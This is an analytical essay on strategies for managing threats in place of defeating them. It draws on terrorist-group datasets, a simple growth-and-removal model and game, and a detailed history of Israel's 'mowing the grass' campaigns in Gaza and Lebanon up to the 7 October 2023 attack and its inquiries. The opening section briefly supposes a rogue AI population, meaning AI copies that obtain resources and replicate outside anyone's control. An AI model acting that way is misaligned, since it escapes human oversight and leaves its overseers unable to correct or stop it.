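# Managing threats instead of defeating them in counterterrorism, organized crime policing and rogue AI

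## Managing a threat instead of defeating it

A managed-threat doctrine is a strategy that aims to hold a threat at a tolerable level indefinitely, without expecting to end it. Governments have followed such strategies against armed groups, criminal organisations and foreign hackers, sometimes openly but more often without naming the practice. The BESA Center's *Mowing the Grass* (2013), by the Israeli academics Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, supplied the best-known label. It describes Israel's use of force against hostile groups as attrition meant to degrade them, not to reach "impossible political goals". Britain's official counterterrorism strategy likewise aims to reduce the risk of terrorism, not to abolish it. Governments would face a similar choice between managing the threat and trying to defeat it if they confronted a rogue AI population, meaning many copies of one or more AI systems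 that run, obtain resources and replicate outside anyone's control.

The usual tool is degradation, which means reducing an adversary's ability to do harm, whatever its intentions. Soldiers or police kill or arrest members, seize weapons and money, break up plots, and start again once the group has recovered. The danger that remains even when this works as intended is called residual risk. A government that adopts the doctrine accepts some of this risk in advance, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the policy has failed.

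### Neighbouring strategies

Elimination means the adversary no longer exists as a working organisation or population. Police eliminated the United Freedom Front, a small group that claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, by arresting all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985. Jones and Libicki (2008) recount the case in *How Terrorist Groups End*, a book from the American research organisation RAND.

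A political settlement leaves a group's members in place but removes their reason for fighting. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) gave up its armed campaign after the negotiations that produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Under a managed-threat doctrine, both the organisation and its reason for fighting persist.

Deterrence discourages an adversary from attacking, while degradation reduces its ability to attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from nuclear attack for fear of retaliation, and neither had to destroy the other's missiles. In practice, campaigns mix the two. Israeli commanders hoped that an occasional large operation would destroy an enemy's rockets and also deter it from attacking for a time.

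Containment keeps a threat within limits of place, size or activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies contained Saddam Hussein's Iraq with sanctions and no-fly zones. Containment is often one part of a managed-threat doctrine. An adversary that stays within its limits may still keep much of its strength.

Harm reduction is more a standard for judging enforcement than a strategy. It measures success by the violence and other damage that enforcement prevents, not by how far it shrinks the market or group. A police force practises harm reduction when it leaves nonviolent drug dealers alone and focuses its arrests on dealers who shoot people. It would consider a year successful if fewer people died, even if there was more cocaine.

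### Why governments settle for it

Few governments would choose an endless campaign if they thought a short one was possible. They turn to managing a threat when eliminating it looks impossible or too costly, a settlement looks unavailable, and the harm looks bearable.

American policy towards al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) came to rest on all of these judgements. Byman's *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Good Enough Doctrine* (2021) explained that Washington had grown sceptical of large counterinsurgency campaigns to remake whole societies. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations tried instead to keep jihadist groups "weak and off balance" through intelligence, military operations and security at home. A bargain seemed out of the question. Jones and Libicki had concluded in 2008 that no political solution was possible with an organisation that wanted to overthrow several governments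 and found a caliphate. The harm at home was also low. Byman's essay noted that the United States had suffered no second attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, and that the government had turned its attention to China and climate change. According to The Atlantic's *Learning to Live With Terrorism* (2016), Barack Obama had already been telling the public that jihadist terrorism was a manageable threat and not an existential one.

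Any of these judgements can be mistaken. Whether harm is bearable depends partly on who bears it. Byman's favourable verdict was that the fight had mostly stayed "over there", while jihadism remained alive and well abroad. Whether a settlement is possible also depends partly on what the government does. Critics of Israel's approach in Gaza objected that it did nothing about the political roots of the conflict. *Why “Mowing the Grass” Won’t Work in Iran*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, repeats the objection. A government that stops looking for a settlement because it believes none exists is less likely to notice if one becomes possible.

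### How terrorist groups have ended

One can check against history whether elimination is out of reach, at least for terrorist groups. Jones and Libicki compiled a list of 648 groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. For each group that had ended, they assigned a single primary cause for its end. They dated the end to the earliest evidence that the group no longer existed or no longer used terrorism.

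| Fate by 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 endings that stopped the terrorism | Share of all 648 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined politics or turned to nonviolence | 114 | 43% | 18% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 17% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 4% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 3% |
| Splintered, members fought on elsewhere | 136 | not counted | 21% |
| Still active | 244 | not counted | 38% |

The percentages people usually quote, in the third column, leave out groups that splintered or were still fighting. Police and soldiers together ended 127 of all 648 groups, or about one in five. That is a low rate for a policy of elimination, though some of the 244 survivors were young in 2006 and have had time to fail since.

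The 43 percent for politics also needs care, because it is not the success rate of negotiation. It includes peace settlements such as those with the IRA and with the FMLN, the Salvadoran guerrilla movement that began to disarm after the accords of January 1992, but also tiny protest groups that set off a few bombs and then went back to demonstrating. One of these was a French group that objected to the American war in Afghanistan in 2001.

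A group's size mattered more than anything else Jones and Libicki measured. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members. Policing worked well against groups with fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. Military force did better against groups big enough to wage an insurgency, but even then it was the main cause of only 19 or 25 percent of endings (the book gives both figures). Religious groups were the hardest to end. Only 32 percent of them had ended, compared with 62 percent of all groups, and the gap remained among groups that had started in the same period. Of the 45 religious groups that ended, 26 splintered, policing ended 13, military force ended three, three took up politics, and none won.

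Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, compared eight datasets to test an old estimate that nine in ten groups die within a year. On average, 52 percent of groups did not outlast their first year, though the figure ranged from 25 to 74 percent across datasets. The three datasets with the lowest rates all drew on RAND records, as Jones and Libicki's did, and Phillips thought smaller datasets probably miss short-lived groups. If so, the RAND list understates how often groups collapse early, and the groups that governments manage for decades are an unusually tough minority.

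Newer data on the long-lived groups are less encouraging. Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020), in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*, compiled data on 760 groups from a different attack database and found religious groups more resilient than others after 2001. Using the same data, Kahn (2024), in *Live and Let Die*, counted 419 groups, or 55 percent, as still active in 2016. The dataset also includes two further endings, merger with another group and inactivity. Coders recorded a group as inactive after five years without attacks if they could find no other explanation.

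Kahn also found that governments were most likely to destroy moderately deadly groups. Each doubling of a group's cumulative death toll at first raised the hazard of a forcible end by about 44 percent, but this increase shrank with each further doubling and eventually became a decrease. Kahn attributes this to states trying harder against deadlier groups, while the deadliest have grown strong enough to survive the effort. The data are observational, so they cannot confirm this explanation, but they fit the earlier finding about size. Both suggest that pessimism about elimination is most justified for large, lethal groups with sweeping aims and has little basis for small ones.

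All these datasets count organisations, so they omit attackers who never joined one. Wessel (2025) argued that lone attackers and digital technologies strain the established account of how terrorism ends.

### A model of growth and removal

A short equation makes the logic of endless pressure easier to see. Suppose a group has N members. When it is small, each member brings in r new ones a year on average. Growth slows as the group nears a ceiling K, the largest membership that its sympathisers, money and hiding places can support. Arrests, deaths and desertions under pressure remove a fraction m of the members each year. Then

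dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − mN

Ecologists use the same equation for a fish stock under steady fishing. The group stops growing or shrinking when recruits exactly replace losses. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by N gives r(1 − N/K) = m, and so

N* = K(1 − m/r)

This holds when m is below r. If m equals or exceeds r, the only resting point is zero, so sustained pressure eliminates the group.

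With the purely illustrative values K = 10,000, r = 0.5 and m = 0.3 a year, the group settles at N* = 10,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 4,000. It then loses 1,200 members and recruits 1,200 others every year for as long as the campaign lasts. The decline is also slow, since a group that starts at its ceiling needs about 5.5 years of this pressure to fall to 5,000.

Now let the pressure stop. With m = 0 the time to grow from N₀ to N₁ is

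t = (1/r) × ln[N₁(K − N₀) / (N₀(K − N₁))]

Growth from 4,000 to 9,000 takes 2 × ln(13.5), or about 5.2 years, and the group is back to about 5,200 after the first year. The years of effort therefore reduce the danger only while they continue and for the few years the group takes to recover.

The French officer David Galula, a theorist of counterinsurgency whom Jones and Libicki quote, compared conventional operations to a fly swatter, because new recruits replace the guerrillas as fast as the army catches them. In an October 2003 memo, Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, asked whether the United States was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting.

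Rumsfeld's two quantities are linked in the model, because raising m can also raise r. Jones and Libicki warned that heavy military force kills civilians and turns the population against the government. If a harsher campaign raises m from 0.3 to 0.4 and r stays at 0.5, the group shrinks from 4,000 to 2,000. If the anger it causes raises r to about 0.67, the group stays at 4,000.

In that better case, yearly removals drop from 1,200 to 800 because fewer members are left to catch. Arrests and killings are an output measure, which counts what the campaign does, while an outcome measure counts the harm that still occurs. Here both fall, but a campaign that raised m from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase yearly removals from 800 to 1,200 and also shrink the group. A commander therefore cannot judge from the number of removals alone whether things are getting better.

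The model is crude in two important ways. It treats m as a constant, but policing is less effective against groups with more than about 1,000 members, so a group that grows past that point may settle at a much larger size. In the model, a handful of survivors can also rebuild the whole organisation whenever r exceeds m. Phillips's first-year figures suggest that real groups that small often collapse on their own, so eliminating a weak group may be easier than the equation implies.

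### What has to hold

The approach assumes that the defender can keep up the pressure, that the adversary's capability per member stays bounded, and that the defender can see what is happening.

Keeping up the pressure means holding m at its level for decades, through changes of government, budget cuts and other wars. An air force also needs bases and overflight rights, and police need courts that convict and prisons that hold those convicted. The illustrative group recovers more than a fifth of what it lost in one year of neglect, so a defender can tolerate a short lapse but not a long one.

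The equation omits the assumption about capability, since N counts people and not what they can do. Total danger is closer to N multiplied by the harm that an average member can cause. If that harm doubles, the defender must cut the group from 4,000 to 2,000 to keep total danger the same, and if a few members could cause a catastrophe, no number above zero is tolerable. Inbar and Shamir warned in their closing sentence, which CSIS quotes, that their strategy might become outdated if non-state groups acquired more powerful capabilities or came to resemble states. The CSIS commentary, written during the war with Iran, applied the point to Iran itself, which it said would keep enough drones and missiles to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz even after heavy losses. It argued that repeated strikes would also strengthen Iran's desire for a nuclear weapon, in which case the pressure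 itself increases capability.

Sight matters because the defender never observes N directly. Intelligence officers infer it from intercepted messages, informers, captured documents and attacks. They would expect a quiet year if the group were stuck at 4,000 and short of weapons, but also if it had grown to 6,000 and were saving its strength for one large operation. Carrying on as before is the right response only in the first case.

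## Israel's "mowing the grass" strategy, 2002 to 2023

Israeli officers compared their operations to cutting grass before scholars adopted the phrase. MERIP's *Israel's Operation Mow the Lawn* (2012), an essay critical of that November's fighting in Gaza, observed that many Israeli officials and commentators were using the metaphor. Inbar and Shamir, who approved of the approach, developed it into an account of national strategy in an article published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. They acknowledged that the phrase came from officers and appeared in no doctrinal document, so the strategy is partly their reconstruction.

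Their premise is that Israel faces a "protracted intractable conflict" with Hamas, the Islamist movement that has ruled Gaza since 2007, and with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. In The Jerusalem Post in July 2014, they argued that Hamas was too deeply rooted in Palestinian society for an army to remove and too committed to Israel's destruction to accept a settlement, but that Israel could still reduce the group's capabilities.

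For long periods Israel absorbs some attacks and answers with limited strikes. *‘Mowing the grass’ in Gaza*, Inbar's 2018 article for the Jerusalem research institute JISS, explains that Israel does this partly to win international legitimacy for later, larger operations. When the attacks become intolerable, Israel launches a short, heavy operation that destroys weapons, kills commanders and, it hopes, frightens the survivors into a period of quiet.

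Inbar and Shamir contrasted this with two Western schools of counterinsurgency. One tries to win over the population so that insurgents lose their support, and the other focuses on destroying the insurgents. Both aim to end the war. Israel had no prospect of winning over Gazans and did not expect to destroy Hamas.

Israel also did not entirely want to defeat Hamas. Shamir and Hecht (2014), in *Gaza 2014*, explained that Israel needed a government in Gaza strong enough to restrain smaller armed groups, and saw no candidate other than Hamas. *Five Lessons from Israel's Wars in Gaza*, published by War on the Rocks, quotes an Israeli analyst as saying that the aim was to "break their bones without putting them in the hospital". Israel wanted Hamas too weak to attack but still able to police the territory, and it had to judge both from outside.

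Shamir and Hecht also described a more ambitious hope that each operation would stop the current attacks and delay the next round, and that the accumulated defeats would eventually persuade the enemy to stop fighting altogether. Strategists call this cumulative deterrence. It is hard to reconcile with the premise that the enemy's ideology makes the conflict intractable, because it assumes that enough punishment will permanently change the enemy's behavior.

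### The operations from 2002 to 2021

The BESA Center study examined the first four operations below. The death tolls are rounded, and those for Gaza are disputed.

| Operation | Length | Main aim | Palestinian or Lebanese deaths | Israeli deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive Shield, West Bank, 2002 | About six weeks | Break up the groups behind suicide bombings | About 500 | About 30 soldiers | Bombings fell every year to 2005 |
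| Second Lebanon War, 2006 | 34 days | Recover two captured soldiers, stop rocket fire, push Hezbollah back from the border | About 1,100 | About 160 | A mostly quiet border until October 2023 |
| Cast Lead, Gaza, 2008–09 | 22 days | Reduce rocket fire, restore deterrence | 1,200 to 1,400 | 13 | A ceasefire that largely held for two years |
| Pillar of Defense, Gaza, 2012 | 8 days | Stop rocket fire, restore deterrence | About 170 | 6 | About 19 months of relative quiet |
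| Protective Edge, Gaza, 2014 | 50 days | Restore quiet, then destroy tunnels into Israel | 1,600 to 2,100 | 72 to 81 | Little fire for more than three years |
| Guardian of the Walls, Gaza, 2021 | 11 days | Stop rocket fire, damage tunnels and rocket production | About 260 | 13 | No large round with Hamas for about 28 months |

The clearest fall in violence came after 2002. *From Cast Lead to Protective Edge*, a RAND history (Cohen, Johnson et al., 2017), reports 53 successful suicide attacks in 2002, 26 in 2003, 12 in 2004 and eight in 2005. Israeli security forces foiled another 159 plots in 2004, so the groups were still trying. But the West Bank is weak evidence for occasional mowing, because after Defensive Shield the army kept re-entering Palestinian cities to make arrests, and Israel built a barrier along much of the territory's edge. This pressure was close to the constant removal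 rate in the growth model, and the decline can't be credited to any single operation.

The Lebanese front stayed quiet the longest, and Hezbollah's arsenal perhaps regrew the most. Hezbollah had about 15,000 rockets at the start of the 2006 war and, by common estimates, more than 100,000 by the early 2020s. Yet for 17 years after the war, it mostly did not fire them. Deterrence is the likelier explanation, since degradation cannot explain restraint while the arsenal was growing. Israel also had reason to fear another war, so deterrence worked in both directions.

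In Gaza the quiet was shorter and often ended for reasons largely unrelated to the damage Israel had done. Operation Cast Lead began in December 2008 with air strikes that surprised Hamas, followed by a ground invasion. Israel wrecked police stations, ministries, tunnels and factories but, as Cohen and colleagues recount, killed only a fraction of Hamas's fighters. The ceasefire began to break down in March 2011. Smaller jihadist groups stepped up their attacks, and Hamas could not suppress them without appearing to police Gaza for Israel. Meanwhile, the Arab uprisings had brought Hamas weapons from Libya and, in 2012, a friendlier government in Egypt.

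Operation Pillar of Defense opened in November 2012 with the killing of Ahmed Jabari, Hamas's military chief. Israel struck more than 1,500 targets and mobilised 57,000 reservists, but did not send them into Gaza. The strategy's best year in Gaza was 2013, when armed groups there fired only 63 rockets and 11 mortar shells, none of which caused an Israeli casualty.

Egypt's new president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, saw Hamas as an ally of his domestic enemies, and by June 2014 his army had closed more than 1,500 of an estimated 1,800 smuggling tunnels into Gaza. Shamir and Hecht estimate that this roughly halved Hamas's revenue. They argue that Hamas escalated in the hope that an international crisis would force its neighbours to relax their restrictions, and that it was willing to endure far more damage than in 2012. Israel had expected a repeat of Pillar of Defense and was surprised when Hamas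 fought on. The 2014 ceasefire came after 50 days of fighting, compared with eight in 2012, and after much heavier damage to Gaza.

Protective Edge started with air strikes alone. On 17 July fighters came through a tunnel to the edge of an Israeli border village, and ground troops entered Gaza to find the other tunnels. They destroyed 32 before withdrawing on 4 August. Hamas accepted a ceasefire three weeks later in return for little more than a larger fishing zone. Shamir and Hecht wrote that winter that the months since had been the quietest on the Gaza border in decades.

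By 2018 that quiet was breaking down. The Washington Institute described a weekend when Gazan groups launched about 200 rockets, though it thought memories of the 2014 war still discouraged Hamas from a wider conflict. Israel launched its next large operation in May 2021, after Hamas fired rockets towards Jerusalem during a confrontation over the city. Israel also fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023, and Hamas stayed out of the fighting both times.

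### Whether the grass grew back stronger

The record of rocket and mortar fire from Gaza, by Hamas and other groups together, suggests that Hamas did not begin each round with roughly the same weapons as the last, as it would have if the operations had kept its strength level. The figures are rounded, except for the 2012 count, which covers only rockets.

| Round | Farthest reach | Projectiles fired | Average per day |
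|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | About 40 km, as far as Beersheba | About 800 | About 35 |
| 2012 | About 75 km, as far as Tel Aviv | More than 1,450 | About 180 |
| 2014 | More than 100 km | About 4,500 | About 90 |
| 2021 | Up to 250 km, by Hamas's account | About 4,300 | About 390 |

The 2014 average is low because it covers 50 days that included several truces. In the first days of that campaign, the groups fired 115 to 177 projectiles a day, and the variation had little to do with how hard Israel was bombing.

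Gaza's armed groups also rebuilt their rocket stocks after the 2014 war, despite a blockade by Israel and Egypt. The war was the heaviest operation Israel had carried out in Gaza until then. Israeli estimates before the war put the groups' arsenal at around 10,000 rockets. Shamir and Hecht report that about a fifth of Hamas's arsenal remained at the end, which suggests roughly 2,000. In 2021, the groups fired more than twice that many in 11 days.

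After the 2012 operation, Hamas concentrated on digging long tunnels under the border. When Israel discovered that 500 tons of cement meant for civilian building had gone into one of them, it stopped the flow of construction materials. Israel destroyed the known tunnels in its 2014 campaign and completed an underground barrier by the end of 2021. This reduced the threat from cross-border tunnels, at least until Hamas could find a way through or over the barrier. But the tunnel network inside Gaza, which protected fighters and rockets from air strikes, kept growing.

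*How the Weak Deter the Strong* argues that this internal network gave Hamas a deterrent of its own. The network raised the losses Israel could expect in a ground invasion, so Hamas could be fairly confident that Israel would not reoccupy Gaza. This let Hamas plan around the weaknesses of air power. If that is right, each Israeli operation made the next one harder.

Deaths in Israel rose more slowly than the number of projectiles fired. Three civilians died there in 2008–09 and about a dozen in 2021, although the groups fired more than five times as many projectiles in half the time. Shelters helped, as did Iron Dome, which Israel brought into service in 2011 to shoot down incoming rockets. By this measure the threat stayed tolerable for most Israelis, but that was due in large part to these defences, and the operations had not kept Hamas's capability down.

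### Why both sides might repeat the cycle

Gibilisco's formal model, also called *Mowing the Grass* (2023), starts from the puzzle of why Hamas would build rockets it expects Israel to destroy, and why Israel would destroy rockets it expects Hamas to rebuild.

The model has two players, a terrorist group and a government, and no final round. The group decides how much to invest in its capacity, which carries over from one period to the next, and the government decides whether to attack and destroy that capacity. Each knows the other's interests and sees what the other has done. Gibilisco shows that both may still have reason to act unpredictably, and uses this to explain why Hamas's attacks with its home-made Qassam rockets rose and fell. He also uses the fitted model to study how violence would change if governments were more patient or lost more from each attack.

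A much simpler game gives the flavour of the argument. Suppose the group is either armed or disarmed. Each year in which it is armed costs the government D, and an operation that disarms it costs C. A disarmed group rebuilds with probability p in any year, so quiet lasts 1/p years on average. If the government cares as much about the future as the present, an operation is worth its cost when

D/p > C

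The group makes a similar calculation. Rebuilding costs it B, each armed year is worth b to it, and the government attacks an armed group with probability q in any year. The group then keeps its weapons for 1/q years on average, and rebuilding is worthwhile when

b/q > B

Say that an operation costs as much as three years of living with rockets, and that rebuilding costs the group as much as two armed years are worth. Three outcomes can then sustain themselves:

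- The group always rebuilds at once, so the government never bothers to attack.
- The government always attacks at once, so the group never bothers to rebuild.
- The group rebuilds with probability 1/3 and the government attacks with probability 1/2. Quiet then lasts three years on average and armed periods last two.

The last outcome is mowing the grass. Neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so repeated force is rational in that sense. Yet in this simple game the government is no better off than if it had put up with the rockets, because each operation harms it exactly as much as the prevented attacks would have. It comes out ahead only if the quiet lasts longer than is needed to make up for that harm.

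*Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) identified 1,266 episodes of attack and counterattack between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, using UN security reports that divide Gaza into four areas. A typical episode lasted a day or two, and the lull before the next averaged eight days. Each episode killed an average of 0.9 Gazans and 0.02 Israelis.

Berman and colleagues then estimated how much damage each side inflicted in response to the damage it had just suffered. Suppose each side answers with one unit of damage plus half of what it received. An attack that does ten units of damage brings a reply of six, then four, then three, with later replies falling towards two rather than zero. The researchers found this general pattern in Gaza, where both sides discouraged large attacks but tolerated a steady level of small ones, and call it incomplete deterrence.

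Berman and colleagues concluded in an April 2024 draft that large Israeli operations made Gazan groups respond less violently afterwards and that Iron Dome had no such effect. That would be good evidence for Inbar and Shamir's argument. But in the abstract of a later 2024 version, they say missile defence made the Gazan response less aggressive and do not mention the large operations. Because the finding changed so much between versions, it is a weak basis for a national strategy.

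Earlier research was less favourable to Israel. A 2010 study by Haushofer and colleagues found that Israeli military action led Palestinians to escalate. Other economists soon showed that such results depended heavily on how much time researchers allowed between an attack and the response. Before 2023, there was no firm statistical evidence that the operations either deterred Hamas or provoked it.

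### What the critics said before the attack of October 2023

Many critics objected that Israel had no political strategy to go with the military one. Crisis Group's *The Next Round in Gaza* (March 2014) warned that neither side wanted a large war but neither intended to press for peace, and that a miscalculation was likely; war began within four months. Kirchofer's *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (2017) defended wearing down an enemy by repeatedly frustrating its attacks, but added that terrorism would probably return if its underlying causes remained.

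Inbar and Shamir replied in The Jerusalem Post that no settlement was available and that "buying time is a legitimate goal". They thought Western critics were too attached to finding solutions. Their reply is fair if Hamas's hostility was fixed and Israel was doing nothing to close off alternatives. The second condition is hard to accept given a later article by Inbar, published by JISS, which argued that Hamas rule in Gaza served Israel because the split between Gaza and the West Bank weakened the Palestinian national movement. To that extent, Israel benefited from the lack of a Palestinian partner for peace and had reason to preserve it.

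Inbar also rejected economic relief for Gaza. He cited research that found no direct link between poverty and terrorism, and argued that hardship might eventually turn Gazans against Hamas. But he accepted that money affected the timing of attacks, since Hamas tended to escalate when short of cash. Crisis Group observed the same incentive after a long-range rocket hit the Israeli village of Mishmeret in 2019. Inbar saw paying Hamas to stay quiet as giving in to blackmail. To anyone who mainly wanted fewer rockets, the payments were also a possible way to delay attacks, and Israel could compare their cost with that of another operation.

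The most serious objection to the strategy was that it killed civilians. Between 3,200 and 4,000 Palestinians and a little over 100 Israelis died in the four Gaza operations from 2008 to 2021. The share of civilians among the dead is disputed. For 2014, Cohen and colleagues cite a UN count of 2,133 Palestinian dead, 1,489 of them civilians, and an Israeli estimate of 1,598 dead, three-quarters of them combatants. The 2014 fighting also displaced about 500,000 people, more than a quarter of Gaza's population.

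In a 2018 London School of Economics blog post, Reiff drew on the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy to explain the imbalance. Levy argued that Israelis had become less willing to lose soldiers and more willing to accept heavy force, so the army shifted risk from its own troops to Palestinian civilians. By his figures, the number of Palestinian civilian casualties for each Israeli soldier casualty rose from 6 in the uprising of the late 1980s to 86 in Cast Lead.

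Shamir and Hecht blamed Hamas for many of these deaths, because it fired from homes, schools and hospitals and sometimes hoped to provoke strikes that would kill civilians. They treated Israelis' aversion to civilian deaths and foreign criticism as limits on how much force Israel could use. Neither point settles whether two or three years of quiet could justify killing hundreds of civilians each time, when the planners expected to have to do it again.

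Critics on the Israeli right and their American allies wanted Israel to defeat Hamas. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Defeating Hamas vs. “Mowing the Grass”*, an advocacy piece criticizing Inbar and Shamir, pointed to the longer-range rockets and new tunnels Hamas had acquired since 2009. After the 2021 operation, Tikvah's *How Continuing to “Mow the Grass” Might Lead to Israel’s Reoccupation* (2021) predicted that Israelis would tire of temporary quiet and demand lasting security, which it said only reoccupying some or all of Gaza could provide.

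Inbar and Shamir argued in 2014 that if Israel overthrew Hamas, it would have to govern Gaza itself or let a more radical group or chaos take over. They weighed those dangers against the harm from another limited round of fighting, so their argument held only while the rounds stayed limited. Israel did not set out to remove Hamas from power until after the attack of 7 October 2023.

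## The attack of 7 October 2023 and Israeli strategy since

On the morning of 7 October 2023, a Jewish holiday, Hamas and smaller groups sent thousands of fighters from Gaza into southern Israel. They launched 3,889 rockets and 57 drones to cover the assault, according to army figures reported by the news agency JNS. Small drones dropped explosives on the border's cameras, communications masts and remote-controlled guns, while fighters blasted or bulldozed gaps in the fence. The attackers overran the headquarters of the Gaza Division, the army formation guarding the border, and the division stopped functioning for several hours. Many residents of nearby villages had to fend for themselves until soldiers arrived.

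The attackers killed about 1,200 people, roughly 800 of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. The death toll was more than ten times Israel's losses in the four earlier Gaza operations. Byman and colleagues at CSIS calculated that the attack killed more than one in every 10,000 Israelis.

The fullest official explanations come from two internal inquiries. The army released its findings on 27 February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published an eight-page summary of its findings on 4 March.

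### Why Israel was unprepared

Israeli officers thought they had deterred Hamas, according to the army findings summarised in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). They ranked Hamas behind Iran and Hezbollah, and saw it as a pragmatic government that valued its rule over Gaza and wanted quiet there. They believed that the 11-day operation of May 2021 had frightened it and largely dealt with its tunnels. The army later concluded that Hamas had come out of 2021 more confident and capable. Hamas then stayed out of Israel's fights with Islamic Jihad in 2022 and 2023, which seemed to confirm that it was deterred. The army's inquiry found that Hamas had deliberately encouraged this belief, though much of the time it only had to hold its fire.

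The border defences depended on the same belief. The army had designed the barrier to control mass protests and stop small raids, and relied on its intelligence officers to warn of larger attacks, which the barrier could not stop. Missile defence had a less direct effect. It kept Israeli deaths from rockets low, so governments could tolerate Hamas's growing strength for longer. The army still considered rockets and mortars the main threat from Gaza, and on 7 October the barrage drove soldiers into shelters as the ground assault began.

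Israel also let money into Gaza to preserve calm. From 2018 it allowed Qatar to send cash, at first about $15 million a month, and by 2023 it had given work permits to some 18,000 Gazans. The army had assumed that better living conditions would make Hamas less willing to fight. The Shin Bet concluded that Qatari money had reached Hamas's military wing and helped it arm. In *Qatar blasts Shin Bet probe*, Qatar denied that any of its aid had gone to any part of Hamas. Even if Qatar is right and every dollar went to poor families and civil servants, Hamas had fewer bills to pay and could spend more of its own revenue on weapons.

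The Gaza border was short of troops because the army had sent them elsewhere. Israeli newspapers reported that two commando companies, about 100 soldiers, had moved from the border to the West Bank two days before the attack. A force that small could not have stopped thousands of fighters, but it might have saved some of the villages. The army had made a more important decision earlier, when it chose to guard Gaza thinly and keep most units on routine duty in the West Bank, where violence was rising. That choice made sense if Hamas was deterred.

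Israel had warnings before the attack. In 2022, military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for overrunning the Gaza Division, which it code-named Jericho Wall, and dismissed it as unrealistic. According to the New York Times, an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior played the warning down. On the night before the attack, Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Shin Bet agents discounted this because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier. At 4:30 a.m. the agency's chief, Ronen Bar, briefed his deputies on the worrying signs, and a small team went south in case of an infiltration.

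The agents' reasoning about the SIM cards was sound but incomplete. Suppose such a sign appears before every mass attack and also once a year for innocent reasons, and that a mass attack comes once in 20 years. Then only about one sign in 21 precedes an attack. But the burden of reinforcing the border on all 21 nights would be very small compared with 1,200 deaths. Israeli officials seem to have considered whether an attack was likely, when they also needed to consider how bad the consequences would be if they were wrong. The army inquiry found a similar gap over the longer term. According to DW, it said that nobody had seriously discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

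### What failed

Shamir, who had helped name the old strategy, abandoned it within weeks of the attack. In a BESA Center commentary that October, he declared the end of "mowing the grass" and said Israel had to uproot Hamas from Gaza. The inquiries give some support to the view that the strategy was wrong in principle. The army said Israel had been stuck in a loop of periodic operations, under the illusion that it could contain Hamas or gradually weaken it. According to Ynet, the Shin Bet found that Hamas had emerged stronger from the 2021 operation, which had appeared successful.

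But these findings concern only one adversary, so they do not show that managing a threat must always fail. By 2023 Hamas also had the state-like traits that Inbar and Shamir had warned about: it governed about two million people, collected taxes and could field thousands of trained fighters. The inquiries fit the narrower conclusion that Israel kept managing Hamas after the group had grown too strong for that to be safe. Nobody seems to have decided in advance how strong Hamas could become before Israel needed to change its strategy.

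Others thought the strategy was sound but that Israel had applied it too gently. In its summary, the Shin Bet leaned towards this view. It blamed a policy that put calm first, the erosion of Israeli deterrence, and a reliance on intelligence and defences instead of offensive action. Kubovich and Lis (2025), in *Qatari cash to Hamas key to Oct. 7 attack preparation*, reported that a month before the attack the agency had recommended killing senior figures in Gaza. This view has some merit, because Israel had not fought a large round with Hamas for 28 months and so had neglected the periodic operations that its own strategy called for.

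The longer record is evidence against this explanation, however. Gaza's armed groups rebuilt their rocket stocks even after the 2014 war, and Hamas has replaced the many senior commanders Israel has killed since 2023. The Shin Bet also had a reason to favor this explanation, because it put much of the blame on politicians who had chosen calm. An earlier wave of assassinations might have disrupted the plan, or it might have started a war when Israel's border defenses were just as poorly prepared.

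The inquiries are the most direct evidence that intelligence and readiness failed. Israel had Hamas's attack plan, saw warning signs the night before and had too few soldiers in place. Bar acknowledged that the massacre could have been prevented if his agency had acted differently, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli Shin Bet acknowledges 'failure' in preventing Oct. 7 attack*. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations, judged several inadequate, and concluded that the army had failed despite having high-quality intelligence. Whatever the merits of Israel's strategy, a few battalions on alert would probably have made the attack a much smaller disaster.

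But Israel's readiness was tied to its strategy. Managing a threat is appealing partly because it frees troops and attention for other things, and Israel used both elsewhere. Keeping a large force on the Gaza border for years, against an enemy the army believed was deterred, would have removed much of that benefit.

The political explanation is harder to test. The army acknowledged that Israel had considered Hamas illegitimate but had made no effort to develop another government for Gaza. Ynet reported that the army also found that Hamas had been strengthened by Israel's long-standing policy of dealing with it and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, separately. The Shin Bet thought Israel's treatment of Palestinian prisoners and the domestic fight over the courts had also affected Hamas's calculations. None of this proves that negotiations would have prevented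 the attack. Hamas had been developing plans to defeat the army's Gaza Division since 2016, and no inquiry suggests that an Israeli offer would have made it stop. A rival Palestinian government might still have denied Hamas the territory and revenue it needed to build an army, though Israel would have had to find one able to survive in Gaza.

There is detailed official evidence about missed signals but much less about why governments chose the policy, because the two security agencies were investigating themselves and had no authority to judge ministers. Three years on, Israel had no state commission of inquiry. Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, noted that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was the only senior political or security leader from the time of the attack who had not endorsed one. Netanyahu argued that such a commission, whose members the president of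 the Supreme Court would appoint, would be biased. In June 2026 the High Court also ruled that the state comptroller, a government auditor, had exceeded his authority in his reports on the failures.

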